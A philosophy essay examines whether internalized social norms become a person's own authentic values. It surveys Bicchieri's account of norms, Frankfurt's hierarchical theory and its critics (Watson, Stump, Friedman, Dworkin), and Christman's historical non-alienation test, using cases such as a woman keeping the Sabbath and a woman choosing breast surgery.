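# Whether Internalized Social Norms Become a Person's Own Authentic Values

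## What it means to internalize a norm and to have a value of one's own

People learn most of the rules they live by before they are old enough to judge them. Parents, churches, schools and neighbours teach a child what counts as decent dress, a good marriage or a fair share. The child often grows up to hold these standards as values, meaning that she thinks they are worth upholding and judges her choices by them. Philosophers of personal autonomy ask when such a value is the person's own and when other people have merely instilled it. The present debate goes back to the 1970s, when Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin tried to explain this ownership in terms of a person's desires about her own desires. Feminist philosophers later pressed the question with cases of women who had learned to want a subordinate place.

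Whether internalized norms count as a person's own values matters because others owe her choices respect partly on the ground that they are hers. A theory that treats her values as alien to her therefore gives a pretext to anyone who wants to overrule her. But if every sincere conviction counts as the person's own, we cannot object on grounds of autonomy when a cult trains its members to approve of their obedience.

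### Three ways of following a norm

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people in a group follow partly because others follow it and expect them to. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines it more exactly in *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of a book on how harmful practices change. A rule is a social norm when people prefer to conform to it on condition that they believe most of the people who matter to them conform (an empirical expectation) and believe most of those people think they ought to conform (a normative expectation). "Prefer" here means only that someone would choose the act, all things considered. A mother may hit her child harder than she would like to because the neighbours hit theirs and would look down on her if she held back. Bicchieri calls the people who matter the reference network, and they need not live nearby. One of the chapter's examples is a Pakistani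 man who killed his daughter in Milan, where he had lived for twenty years. He cared about what relatives and friends in his home village thought.

People can follow the same rule for different reasons. Some obey because they fear punishment, and stop when nobody can punish them. Others obey because the people around them do and expect it of them. They may think the rule is a good one, as many people think of returning favours, and still drop it once they see that hardly anyone else follows it. Still others think the rule is right and would follow it even when surrounded by people who break it. Bicchieri imagines two women, Anan and Dayo, who both say that a wife should not commit adultery. Anan thinks that adulterers always get caught, while Dayo thinks that adultery is a breach of trust. If adultery became impossible to detect, Anan could easily change her mind, but Dayo would not.

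An observer who sees only behaviour cannot tell these motives apart. In a UNICEF study of violence against children that Bicchieri cites, half of the caregivers in the median country who judged physical punishment to be wrong used it anyway. Perhaps each saw others punishing children and assumed they approved of it. A better way to find the motive is to ask what the person would do if the others stopped. People's excuses can also reveal their motives. Someone who defends a selfish division of money by pointing out that other people are also selfish had been following a social norm of fairness rather than a deeper conviction.

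### What internalization adds

Internalization is the process by which a norm comes to guide a person even when nobody is watching or enforcing it. On Bicchieri's account, it usually means that the person has formed moral beliefs that match her society's standards and give her a reason to conform whatever others do. She often feels guilty when she breaks the norm, but guilt is weak evidence of internalization, because a person may feel guilty about openly taking the larger share and yet give the other party nothing when she can hide the choice.

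The same rule can be a social norm for one person and a moral conviction for another. Bicchieri's example is female genital cutting, which some people support regardless of what their peers do, while others support it only as long as their peers expect it. The phrase "internalized social norm" therefore refers both to a rule that a group maintains through mutual expectation and to a member who no longer needs that expectation to follow it.

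Psychologists distinguish degrees of internalization, and the lower degrees are not enough to make a norm a person's own value. For example, a woman alone in her room can feel ashamed of breaking a rule about modesty even though she thinks the rule is nonsense. Full conviction doesn't prove that a value is a person's own either, since thorough indoctrination also produces it.

### Autonomy, authenticity and four distinctions

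Autonomy is self-government, which means acting on motives and values that are one's own and that one is competent to assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides its requirements into competence conditions and authenticity conditions. Competence conditions concern a person's abilities, such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern a person's relation to a given desire or value. A person can meet one kind of condition without meeting the other. A man acting on a hypnotist's suggestion may reason flawlessly about how to carry it out, while a woman in a panic may be unable to act on values that are wholly her own. Whether internalized norms become a person's own values is mainly a question of authenticity, although several theories answer it in terms of competence.

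Outside this debate, "authenticity" often has a broader meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) traces an ideal, influential since Rousseau, of a life that expresses who one really is, in which a person's deepest commitments may sometimes outweigh the conclusions of rational reflection. In this sense, a person can govern herself and still live in a way that doesn't express how she understands herself. Theorists of autonomy usually ask the narrower question of whether a particular desire or value is really a person's own.

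A second distinction is between local autonomy, which concerns a single choice, and global autonomy, which concerns a whole life. The stock example is the addicted smoker, who runs her life competently but cannot govern this one habit. The distinction matters for absorbed norms because someone can hold a value that fails a test of autonomy and still be an autonomous person, with all the standing that brings. Any reasonable test of basic autonomy must be one that most adults pass, though perhaps hardly anyone would pass a test of ideal autonomy, which requires that no distorting influence remain.

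Theories also disagree about whether a value's content affects whether it is one's own. On a procedural, or content-neutral, account, any value can be one's own if it passes the right process of reflection. A wish to live for one's family can pass as easily as a wish to depend on nobody. Bad values can pass too, so governing oneself remains distinct from governing oneself rightly. Substantive accounts build moral or evaluative standards into autonomy. Strong versions restrict what a person can autonomously value, so that a preference for subservience, for example, can never qualify. Weakly substantive accounts do not restrict content in this way, but require the person to have certain attitudes toward herself, such as self-respect. Critics of the strong versions object that they count only ways of life the theorist already approves of as autonomous. Defenders reply that a purely procedural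 test accepts values deeply ingrained by oppression.

The last distinction is between two kinds of "relational autonomy" theories, which treat autonomy as bound up with social relations and are mostly feminist in origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* divides them into causally and constitutively relational accounts. On causal accounts, parents, teachers and friends help to produce the abilities that autonomy requires, and bad relationships can stunt those abilities. On constitutive accounts, social conditions are part of what autonomy is. The two can disagree about a slave whose powers of reflection are entirely sound. If social conditions matter only as causes, she may still be autonomous. The philosopher Marina Oshana, who takes the constitutive view, holds that she is not, because she lacks actual power over the direction of her life. This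 division is independent of the one about content. Andrea Westlund, for example, includes a relation to other people in the definition of autonomy but leaves the content of a person's values open.

### The socialization argument

The difficulty with absorbed values fits into a short argument.

1. A value is a person's own only if it springs from her self.
2. Upbringing produces the self, including the standards by which she judges her values.
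3. Upbringing is the work of other people, so what it produces comes from outside her.
4. Hence even the values that spring from her self come, in the end, from outside her.
5. If an outside origin disqualifies a value, no value is anyone's own.
6. If an outside origin does not disqualify a value, every absorbed value is the person's own.
7. So either no value is anyone's own, or every absorbed value is.

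Mortimer (2025), in *Becoming authentic*, describes Hana, who in her late teens feels that her parents and community foisted her deepest values on her. She thinks of going abroad, or to college, to become her own person. But she would have to choose among these plans using the values her parents and community gave her, and choosing while ignoring everything she cares about seems no better.

Saying that adults remake themselves over time does not obviously help either. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new values continue her old ones, she is only working out what she already was. If they break with her old ones, she is not the author of the change. Callard's solution is that the person's earlier self depends on the values she is trying to acquire.

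Premises 1, 2, 3 and 6 carry the argument, and every major family of theories rejects one of them.

| What the theory looks to | Premise it denies | Its ground |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 6 | Wherever a value came from, it is hers only if she wants it to move her. |
| History | 6 | Some ways of acquiring a value leave it hers and others do not. |
| Skills of reflection | 2 | Upbringing supplies skills and material, and she keeps shaping the self by using them. |
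| Self-respect and answerability | 1 | Ownership lies in how she regards herself and answers for the value. |
| Content | 6 | Some norms are too false or oppressive to be hers, however she came by them. |
| Existentialist choice | 2 | People make themselves by choosing, and that includes what they make of their upbringing. |
| Community | 3 | The people and traditions that formed her are part of her self. |

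Premise 6 is the most criticized of the four and the weakest, because it treats bedtime stories and brainwashing as the same kind of influence. Justifying its rejection takes more than calling some upbringing oppressive. In *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, Killmister argues that a theory that rejects the premise must draw a principled line between benign and pernicious socialization and explain the mechanism by which the pernicious kind damages autonomy.

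### Julie and Meredith

Killmister uses two cases to compare theories on this point. Julie, a young woman, has recently begun a relationship with a much older man. One morning he suggests that he would find her more attractive if she had larger breasts. Julie reflects on her situation and decides to leave him. Meredith is in exactly the same position, but after reflecting on it she decides to have breast enlargement surgery.

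Killmister expects most readers to consider Julie autonomous and to have at least some doubt about whether Meredith is. That doubt proves nothing by itself, since it may only reflect dislike of Meredith's choice, and Killmister warns that such intuitions can mislead. Killmister deliberately leaves out detail so that we can judge a theory by what further facts we would need to apply it and by its reasons for the verdict.

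Meredith is therefore a good test case, and the theories assess her by very different criteria. John Christman would ask whether she would feel alienated from her desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. Alfred Mele would ask whether she acquired the desire in a way that bypassed her powers of self-control, and whether she could now shed it. Natalie Stoljar would ask whether the norms behind her decision are false or oppressive. Westlund would ask whether she can give reasons that are not simply her partner's, and Paul Benson would ask whether she stands behind the decision as hers.

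Julie's case is a check on these tests. Killmister at one point supposes that Julie's parents took great care to teach her, before she could weigh evidence, that a woman's worth does not depend on her looks, and that Julie could no longer give up this conviction if she tried. Her refusal would then owe as much to early training as Meredith's consent does. Julie would therefore also fail any test that Meredith fails merely for having absorbed a norm.

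Killmister proposes assessing how autonomous each woman is, rather than whether she is autonomous. This depends partly on whether she would still endorse her desire if she knew its full history and the relevant facts about the world, which for Meredith include the history of patriarchy and its usual effects on women who grow up in it. It also depends on how well she understands the operation and herself, and on whether her intention, and then the surgery, match what she values. Killmister accepts that Meredith could score high on all of these, and also holds that a mistaken belief about the politics of implants would not reduce her autonomy if it clashed with none of her commitments.

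### Whether there is a true self to consult

Talk of values as "really" one's own seems to presuppose a true self, and some philosophers doubt that there is one. Garcia's *The Virtue of Authenticity* (2015) opens with the worry that such talk is hopelessly vague. Michel Foucault rejected the idea of a hidden authentic self and recommended shaping one's life as a work of art instead. Richard Rorty called it a myth that people have an inner truth to discover.

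The objection is strongest against the idea of an original self beneath everything society has added. Garcia points out that a wholly unsocialized being, such as an infant, has no self-awareness and so cannot be untrue to itself. If it cannot be inauthentic, it is not authentic in any substantial sense either, and it is useless as a standard for adults. Killmister makes a related point against critics who refuse to treat a thoroughly socialized woman's considered view of her own values as final. If upbringing formed all her values, then either those values now make up her self or the critics must believe in a hidden self that predates her socialization. Most of them deny believing in such a self.

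Someone whose upbringing instilled one bad set of norms along with much else can ask whether those norms fit her other beliefs and commitments. She doesn't need an original self hidden beneath her upbringing to do this.

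## Endorsing one's own desires: Frankfurt's hierarchical account

Harry Frankfurt's account of ownership requires only that a person can take sides among her current desires. Frankfurt set it out in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which ranks desires in a hierarchy in which some desires are about other desires.

### The 1971 account

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as to eat or to pray. People have many of these at once and act on only a few. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and someone can have one without wanting to act on the first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. As teaching notes from Pomona College explain, the doctor wants to have the craving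 but doesn't want it to make him take the drug. When someone does want a desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

A creature without second-order volitions is a wanton. Animals and small children are wantons, and some adults may be. A wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants, and his desires can conflict, but he does not care which of them moves him to act. Frankfurt therefore thinks that the structure of the will, rather than the power of reason, distinguishes persons.

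Frankfurt illustrates the account with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. When the craving wins, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict takes the drug without caring whether he is the sort of person who does. The willing addict is pleased with his craving and wants it to move him. Frankfurt denies that the willing addict's will is free, because he could not have a different one, but holds that he still takes the drug of his own free will. In *Freedom as Satisfaction*, Rostbøll (2004) points out that Frankfurt uses two ideas of freedom here, the power to have a different will and merely having the will one wants. Only having the will one wants bears on whether a desire is one's own.

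An absorbed religious duty can take any of these forms. Suppose Ruth grew up in an observant Jewish family and as an adult still does no work on the Sabbath. On Saturdays she sometimes wants to answer messages from her office, and she also wants to keep the day. If she wants the second desire to prevail, the duty is her own. If she has come to think the rule pointless, but a dread left over from childhood still keeps her from answering, she is like the unwilling addict, and the duty is alien to her. If she follows the stronger desire and doesn't care which it is, she is a wanton about the Sabbath. If the dread would stop her in any case but she is glad that it does, the duty is hers in the way that the craving is the willing addict's.

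### Why the origin makes no difference

None of these verdicts depends on how Ruth acquired the desire. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) sharply distinguishes what causes a desire from what makes it one's own, which he calls identification. Aristotle thought people were responsible for their characters because their choices had helped form them. Frankfurt replies that a person makes a trait her own by identifying with it now, whoever or whatever produced it. She can also disown a trait she produced herself. A man who once cultivated a habit of sarcasm may renounce it and struggle against it. He is still to blame for having cultivated it, but if the habit now overcomes him, it does so against his will.

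Frankfurt's reason is that nobody designs a life from scratch. Motives that come from causes outside a person's control, or from blind chance, work against her will only if she does not want to have them.

Frankfurt's account shows that even if an outside origin does not disqualify a value, some absorbed values are not the person's own. This contradicts a premise the socialization argument relied on. Ruth's parents may have taught her both to keep the Sabbath and to be ashamed of her body. If she wants the duty to move her but wants to be rid of the shame, only the duty is hers.

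### From decision to love

Frankfurt revised the account several times, mainly because critics asked what makes the second-order volition the person's own. "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) explains identification as a decision, which Frankfurt compares to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures could keep checking forever, but has good reason to stop once she is confident that further accurate checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person commits herself to a desire without reservation when she believes that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. The decision makes the desire part of her. A rival desire may persist, but she now opposes it as she would an outside force. She is wholehearted when her second-order volitions also do not conflict with one another.

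Ruth meets this condition if she had doubts in her twenties and then resolved to keep the Sabbath. A woman who has never considered the matter seems to fail it, so the condition would rule out much of what people absorb from their families. A person can also decide on something and remain uneasy about it. Rostbøll, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, thinks this possibility led Frankfurt to stop appealing to decision.

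"The Faintest Passion" (1992) instead requires that the person be satisfied with the endorsing desire. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) summarizes this condition as having no still higher-order aversion to that desire. Frankfurt describes satisfaction as a state of the whole mind with no tendency to alter its condition. A satisfied person need not judge that things are as good as they could be, and may even know of a possible improvement but have no interest in making it. Ruth can therefore meet the condition even if she has never had doubts, provided that she wants the duty to move her and nothing in her inclines her to change this.

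In his later lectures, Frankfurt adds an account of caring. A person may willingly act on an idle wish to flick away a crumb, yet lose the wish without regret. If she cares about something, she wants to keep wanting it and feels she has lapsed if the desire fades. For Frankfurt, love is caring about something for its own sake in a way one cannot start or stop at will. Its object can be a person, an ideal or a tradition.

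The things a person cannot help loving limit what she can bring herself to do. Love may make Ruth as unable to work on a Saturday as dread makes another woman. But dread overpowers the other woman, whereas Ruth wholeheartedly endorses the love that constrains her. Frankfurt grants that particular loves, unlike the wish to survive, depend on a person's experience and may pass, but he does not think this makes them any less hers while they last.

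On this version, Ruth can be wrong about what she values. After moving abroad, she may discover that she loved Friday dinners with her family and that the law itself means little to her. Or she may learn more about the law and find that it conflicts with something she loves more. But Frankfurt holds that once she understands herself and the things she loves as well as she can, she has no mistake left to correct. Being reminded that her parents instilled the love would give her no further reason to give it up.

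### The regress of higher orders

The best-known objection to the 1971 account runs as follows.

1. A first-order desire is a person's own only if she has a second-order volition in its favour.
2. That volition can make the desire her own only if the volition is her own too.
3. A volition becomes her own in the same way as a desire does, through endorsement at the next level up.
4. So no desire is her own unless an endless series of endorsements stands behind it.

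Nobody can complete such a series. *Frankfurt's concept of identification* (Chen, 2024) argues that Frankfurt must therefore accept the regress, stop it arbitrarily, or admit that something besides the hierarchy gives a volition its authority.

In 1971 Frankfurt answered that a person can stop the series by a "decisive commitment" to one of her first-order desires. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that merely refusing to go higher is arbitrary. Frankfurt replied with the comparison to arithmetic. Chen finds it unconvincing, because Frankfurt also allows people to form second-order volitions capriciously or for no reason. Someone may decide on a course without inner conflict and be able to give no reason except that she feels like it. The comparison is also weak for absorbed norms, because the person adding figures has a method that tends to expose mistakes, while Ruth may be free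 of doubt only because nobody taught her how to raise one.

Frankfurt uses the idea of satisfaction to reject premise 3, since satisfaction is not a further attitude and so needs no endorsement of its own. Rostbøll replies that the satisfied person looks much like the wanton, who also has no interest in changing his will. Frankfurt had tried to prevent this by requiring that the absence of restlessness be reflective, meaning it must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of her own state. But Rostbøll doubts that anyone can evaluate her state without taking a stance on it, and a stance would restart the regress.

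Depression raises a related difficulty. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports David Velleman's point that a depressed person may have no inclination to change anything. This matters for absorbed norms because people can stop resisting a norm when it has worn them down. The 2005 lectures provide a partial answer. Frankfurt still counts "weary resignation" as a way of consenting to a motive, but a woman who is resigned to a motive need not want to keep it, and so need not care about it. We can then say that the norm is her own as a motive but not as a value.

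In *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, Stump (1988) revises Frankfurt's account to stop the regress by giving the intellect a role. A second-order desire now expresses a person's reasoning, which may be poor or unconscious, that a certain first-order desire is good to pursue. If the person then asks whether to want that second-order desire, they can only repeat the same reasoning, so the hierarchy ends after two or three levels.

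Stump allows one sort of exception. A man whose Southern Baptist childhood taught him not to drink leaves the religion and joins a sailing club that serves beer after races. He enjoys the beer, but he feels guilty and notices that he still wants to be someone who wills not to drink. Because he has rejected the reasons for this second-order desire, he forms a third-order desire to be rid of it. Whether or not Stump is right about the regress, the example counts against the original account because it shows that a second-order desire can be left over from an upbringing the person has rejected.

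### Authority and values

Watson also asked why second-order desires should have any special authority, a question that would remain even if the series ended at the second level. They are still desires. A person may simply find them in herself, as she may find a craving, and she may be a wanton about them. So having a desire about another desire does not show which desire she sides with. Frankfurt later conceded that a desire's height in the hierarchy is not enough to give it authority, which is why he added decision and then satisfaction to his account.

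Watson instead distinguishes what a person values from what she merely desires. A mother bathing her screaming child may feel a sudden urge to drown it, though she sees nothing good in doing so. The urge is alien to her because it conflicts with her judgement of what is worth doing, and she can make that judgement without having a desire about her desires. Watson observes that people who deliberate usually ask which action is worth doing, rather than which desire they want to act on. On this view, keeping the Sabbath is Ruth's own value if she judges it worth doing.

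Frankfurt's lectures contain a possible reply, which is that people see value in many things that have no place in their lives. Ruth may admire the silence of Trappist monks without silence being one of her values, so judging something good isn't enough to make it one of her values. Stump adds that people can endorse ends they did not arrive at rationally, and notes that Watson came to share this dissatisfaction with the 1975 account.

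Absorbed norms raise a further problem. Parents teach a child that some things are good and others shameful, but they rarely teach her to have second-order desires as such. If Ruth's upbringing was thorough, it shaped the judgements to which Watson gives authority. His account explains well why the urge to drown the child isn't the mother's own, but it does not settle whether the standards Ruth judges by are hers or her parents'.

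### Manipulation that reaches the higher orders

The manipulation objection accepts that endorsement has authority in ordinary cases and asks what happens when someone else has produced the endorsement.

1. A hypnotist or indoctrinator could give a person a desire together with the second-order volition that endorses it.
2. Her desires would then have the same structure as those of someone who came by both in the ordinary way.
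3. If structure alone settles ownership, the desire is as much hers as it is the other person's.
4. But it is not hers.

Alfred Mele describes a well-known case of this kind, in which brainwashers secretly give Beth the values of her colleague Ann. Appealing to third- or fourth-order desires would not help because, as Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, indoctrination may have produced those desires too.

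Frankfurt rejects premise 4. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, his account holds that the cause of a higher-order desire does not matter, only the person's identification with it. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, Frankfurt accepted that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character and that this person would be responsible for what she then did. He argued that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and that the manipulator is one more such circumstance. This position is consistent, and it means that anyone who condemns the manipulator but excuses parents, who also shape a person's character, needs to explain the difference. Its drawback is that a cult can make its doctrines the members' own just by indoctrinating them effectively.

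Stump instead rejects premise 1, using two characters from Dostoevsky's *The Possessed*. If Verkhovensky continuously produced all of Stavrogin's thoughts, Stavrogin would be a puppet and no longer a person. If Verkhovensky produced only an occasional thought, Stavrogin's own intellect would have to accept or reject it, and any resulting second-order volition would be Stavrogin's. This is a fair answer to the case of a hypnotist who plants a single idea, but it works much less well for upbringing, because parents also train the intellect that later accepts or rejects ideas.

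Another response is to keep endorsement but add conditions. Rostbøll borrows several from the philosopher Richard Double, including self-knowledge, a readiness to evaluate one's desires impartially and the power to control one's own mental states. These are meant to address cases like the willing addict, who may have endorsed his craving only because he cannot resist it. Greenspan describes a smoker who has failed repeatedly to quit and decides that she simply needs to smoke while writing. This ends her inner conflict, but perhaps through self-delusion. People can make peace with an inescapable norm in the same way. Double's conditions would rule out some of these cases, but a clear-sighted and fair-minded person may still be judging by standards that others instilled in her.

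### Friedman's reversal

Marilyn Friedman's "Autonomy and the Split-Level Self" (1986) challenges Frankfurt's hierarchy by arguing that when a person's principles conflict with her desires, society may have instilled the principles, while the desires may be her own. Friedman's example is a woman who has learned to believe that a woman's place is at home with her husband and children. She approves of this life on principle, yet it frustrates and depresses her, and she feels urges to do something else. On Frankfurt's account, if she does not want these urges to move her to act, the principle is truly her own and the urges are not. Friedman thinks that the woman's unhappiness, and the wish for change it produces, may be the only reliable guide she has.

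People get their highest principles from the same families and schools that give them their manners and tastes, so a principle's place at the top of the hierarchy is no evidence that it owes less to other people than their manners and tastes do. Friedman objects that hierarchical theories assume an uncaused "true self" at the top. Reflection may not expose the mistake either, because the homemaker judges her discontent by the standards she absorbed, which make it look selfish.

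Suppose a man raised in a church that condemns homosexuality falls in love with another man and wants this love not to move him. On Frankfurt's 1971 account, the prohibition is his own and the love is like the unwilling addict's craving. Frankfurt's later work suggests, more plausibly, that if the man cannot help caring about the person he loves, his will may be divided, in which case there is no settled fact about what he really wants. But Frankfurt also holds that a strong, persistent desire can still be external because the person rejects it. Whether the love is part of a divided will or external to it therefore depends on the man's attitude toward it, and Friedman's point is that this attitude may itself be what he absorbed from his upbringing.

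Stump defends the hierarchical account against a similar objection from Irving Thalberg, who asked why a person's darker and less rational desires should be any less part of her. Stump uses a variation on the biblical story of Tamar, in which a woman bears her rapist's child and one day strikes the boy because he looks like his father. She may repent, or she may tell herself that she hates him and cannot help it. In Stump's view, Tamar identifies with her hatred only if she does not repent, and she does so by forming a second-order volition in its favour. On this view, a person needs a second-order volition to identify even with a dark or irrational desire.

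That is plausible for someone who has sided with her unruly desire, but Friedman's homemaker still condemns her discontent. If the discontent is nevertheless more her own than the principle is, her assent cannot be the reason.

Friedman proposes integration, in which a person should revise her desires in light of her principles and also revise her principles in light of her persistent desires and feelings, with neither level taking priority. To find out whether the Sabbath is her own, Ruth would treat her restlessness on Saturdays as possible evidence against the rule as well as a temptation to overcome. If the rule still made sense to her after she had taken the restlessness seriously, it would have a much better claim to be hers than if she had only suppressed the restlessness.

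Integration has difficulties too. Society also shapes the desires that conflict with people's principles, as when advertising makes them crave a thinner body. And an unwilling addict's craving does not become his own just because it persists against his principles. Friedman can agree, since she does not say that lower desires always take priority, but then integration alone does not settle whether the principle or the desire should change. A very thorough upbringing may also leave no conflict to reconcile. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is happy to put her husband's wishes before her own, and her principles and desires fit together perfectly.

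It is also unclear whether harmony is the right goal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Edwina Barvosa-Carter's argument that ambivalence is inescapable for many people of mixed race, who inherit conflicting values and traditions. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues that ambivalence sometimes makes a person's life go better. This criticism applies more strongly to Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness than to Friedman's integration, which at least lets both sides of a conflict count as evidence.

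### Dworkin's procedural independence

Friedman's case suggests that we cannot tell whether an endorsement is a person's own without knowing something about what shaped it. Gerald Dworkin's hierarchical account already included a condition on how endorsements are shaped. He held that autonomy requires authenticity, meaning that the person identifies with her desires, goals and values. It also requires procedural independence, meaning that nobody has influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to her. Hypnotic suggestion and manipulation are standard examples of such influence.

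With the added requirement, the account can answer the manipulation objection, because the structure of a person's desires is no longer enough to make them her own. The requirement also provides a different way to end the regress. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt's "structural" response to the regress with Dworkin's "procedural" one. For Frankfurt, the series of endorsements ends when the person's will is free of a certain kind of conflict, while for Dworkin it can end with an attitude that she formed under the right conditions.

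On Dworkin's account, a person can have procedural independence without living independently. A nun who vows obedience gives up much of the control over her daily life, but she can do so autonomously if nothing subverted the reflection that led to the vow. The account is therefore content-neutral, and devout people can satisfy it as well as sceptics can.

Dworkin recognized that a full account of procedural independence must distinguish influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it, but clear examples such as hypnosis do not tell us how to classify the influences of an ordinary childhood. Ruth's parents strengthened her ability to reflect by teaching her to read difficult texts and argue about them, but they also restricted its use by making her feel that some questions were disloyal. We cannot disqualify every influence that bypassed her reasoning, since a small child can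 do little reasoning. And if an influence is alien when she would reject it, she will have to judge it by standards that it may have given her.

In *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, Copp argues that a child's lack of choice about her values does not undermine her autonomy, because socialization is what creates an agent capable of autonomy. This is a good reason not to disqualify values merely because they come from upbringing, but it doesn't distinguish Ruth's upbringing from one that would have left her unable to question anything. John Christman's historical test is meant to make this distinction by considering how she would respond to the way she acquired the value.

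### The verdict on Meredith

On Frankfurt's account, whether Meredith's desire for breast surgery is her own depends on what she thinks of her motives, which Killmister does not tell us. If she wants the desire to move her and has no inclination to change this, it is her own, even if her partner prompted it and years of advertising prepared her for it. If she despises herself for wanting to please him and has the operation anyway, the desire is not her own. Julie's refusal is her own under the same conditions, whatever her early training contributed to it.

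On the later account of caring, if Meredith would drop the idea as soon as her partner left, she cares about him or his approval and wants the surgery only as a means. Friedman would pay attention to any resentment at her partner's remark or dread of the operation, even if Meredith dismissed these feelings as childish. Dworkin would need to know whether her partner's influence, or earlier lessons about how women should look, had damaged her ability to judge the remark critically.

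If Meredith is content with her choice after thinking it over, then on Frankfurt's account the desire is authentically hers. Many readers have doubts about how she came to be content, but Frankfurt holds that this makes no difference to whether the desire is hers.

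## How a value was acquired: Christman's test of non-alienation

John Christman agrees with Gerald Dworkin that a person's past affects whether her desires are her own. He makes the answer depend on how she responds, or would respond, to the way she came to have a desire, rather than sorting upbringings into good and bad kinds.

### The three conditions of 1991

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, holds that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions.

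1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or she would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection on the process is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality requires only that the person's beliefs not be manifestly inconsistent and that her preferences be transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C). Christman does not require that a fully informed judge would approve of the desire. He thinks such a requirement would separate autonomy from the judgements real people make about themselves.

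Ruth's wish to keep the Sabbath shows how the conditions work. She acquired it as a girl from Friday dinners, her father's explanations and her parents' disappointment when she broke a rule. She paid no attention to this process at the time, so the first condition depends on whether she would have resisted it if she had paid attention. Suppose she would not have resisted, because she enjoyed the dinners and found the explanations sensible. She would still fail the second condition if her parents had made her too afraid of doubt to think the matter through. She would fail the third if she could accept her upbringing only by telling herself that her parents had left the choice to her, even though she had seen them disown her brother for leaving the faith. If neither is true, the wish is her own, although her parents produced it.

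The second and third conditions also stop the regress that troubled Frankfurt. Ruth's acceptance of her upbringing counts as long as it is free of these defects, so it needs no further acceptance behind it. Christman thinks that Marilyn Friedman's proposal, integration between principles and desires, lacks this protection against manipulation. Brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, and she might go on to develop her whole life according to them.

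Yet Christman holds that no way of forming desires rules out autonomy by itself. For any process a critic names, he says, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. A nervous traveller, for example, might hire a hypnotist to make her enjoy flying. Christman's test is whether she would object to the process.

The test is awkward to apply to early childhood, when people absorb many of their norms. A four-year-old cannot reflect rationally on how her parents are raising her. To ask whether she would have resisted, we have to imagine her with powers of judgement she did not yet have, and it is unclear what standards she would then have used.

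### Mele's objection and Christman's reply

The 1991 conditions concern only the period in which a desire developed. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, points out that a desire that passed the test then would remain autonomous for as long as it existed. Alfred Mele's counterexample is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to experience the drug's effects directly. She succeeds in developing an irresistible desire for heroin. Later she realizes that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and judges it best to get rid of the desire at once, but she can't. The desire would still pass the test, because Alice planned its development and did not resist it.

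Mele concludes that developing a desire autonomously is different from continuing to have it autonomously. He proposes that a person has a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to shed it. Ruth can meet this condition even if she could never stop caring about the Sabbath, as long as she doesn't think she should stop. If at forty she judged the duty pointless and still could not stop caring about it, she would be in Alice's position, even if she had learned it happily.

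Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, reports that Christman conceded in a letter to him that the rationality requirement should also cover the person's present state. Mele welcomed this change, but it does not obviously resolve the case of Alice, who is thinking quite clearly about her craving. In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) extended the test from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states, so it applies directly to absorbed norms.

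Christman also admitted two remaining problems. First, what someone would have done if she had reflected could depend on irrelevant accidents. Second, a person's view of a trait may differ from her view of how she acquired it. His example is that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his crotchety old teacher used. Under the 1991 wording, a pupil who resisted the lessons at every stage might have to regard her playing as not her own, even if she now loves it.

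### The 2009 version

In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks how the person would respond to the value if she reflected on it now. Quante (2012) quotes Christman's revised conditions in *Autonomous by default*. They apply to a person's basic values and commitments, and Christman considers them generally sufficient for autonomy. The two competence conditions require that she have the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive abilities to act on the value, and that she be able to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives. The authenticity conditions require that she would not be alienated from the value if she reflected on it critically and at length, in a variety of circumstances and in light of how she came to have it, and that nothing distort this imagined reflection.

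A person is alienated from a value, in Christman's sense, when she feels and judges that it cannot be part of an acceptable story of her life. She judges this from the standpoint of what Christman calls her diachronic practical identity, which is roughly her sense, built up over time, of who she is and what she lives by. According to Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, an alienated person experiences the value as a constraint, as though an outside force were pressing on her. The value does not fully motivate her, and she wants to reject it, change it and resist its effects.

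A woman might conclude that her deference to older men serves no purpose and yet not mind it. On the 2009 wording of Christman's test, she is not alienated from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, describes the test as one on which either a negative judgement or a negative emotion is enough for alienation, so she would count as alienated.

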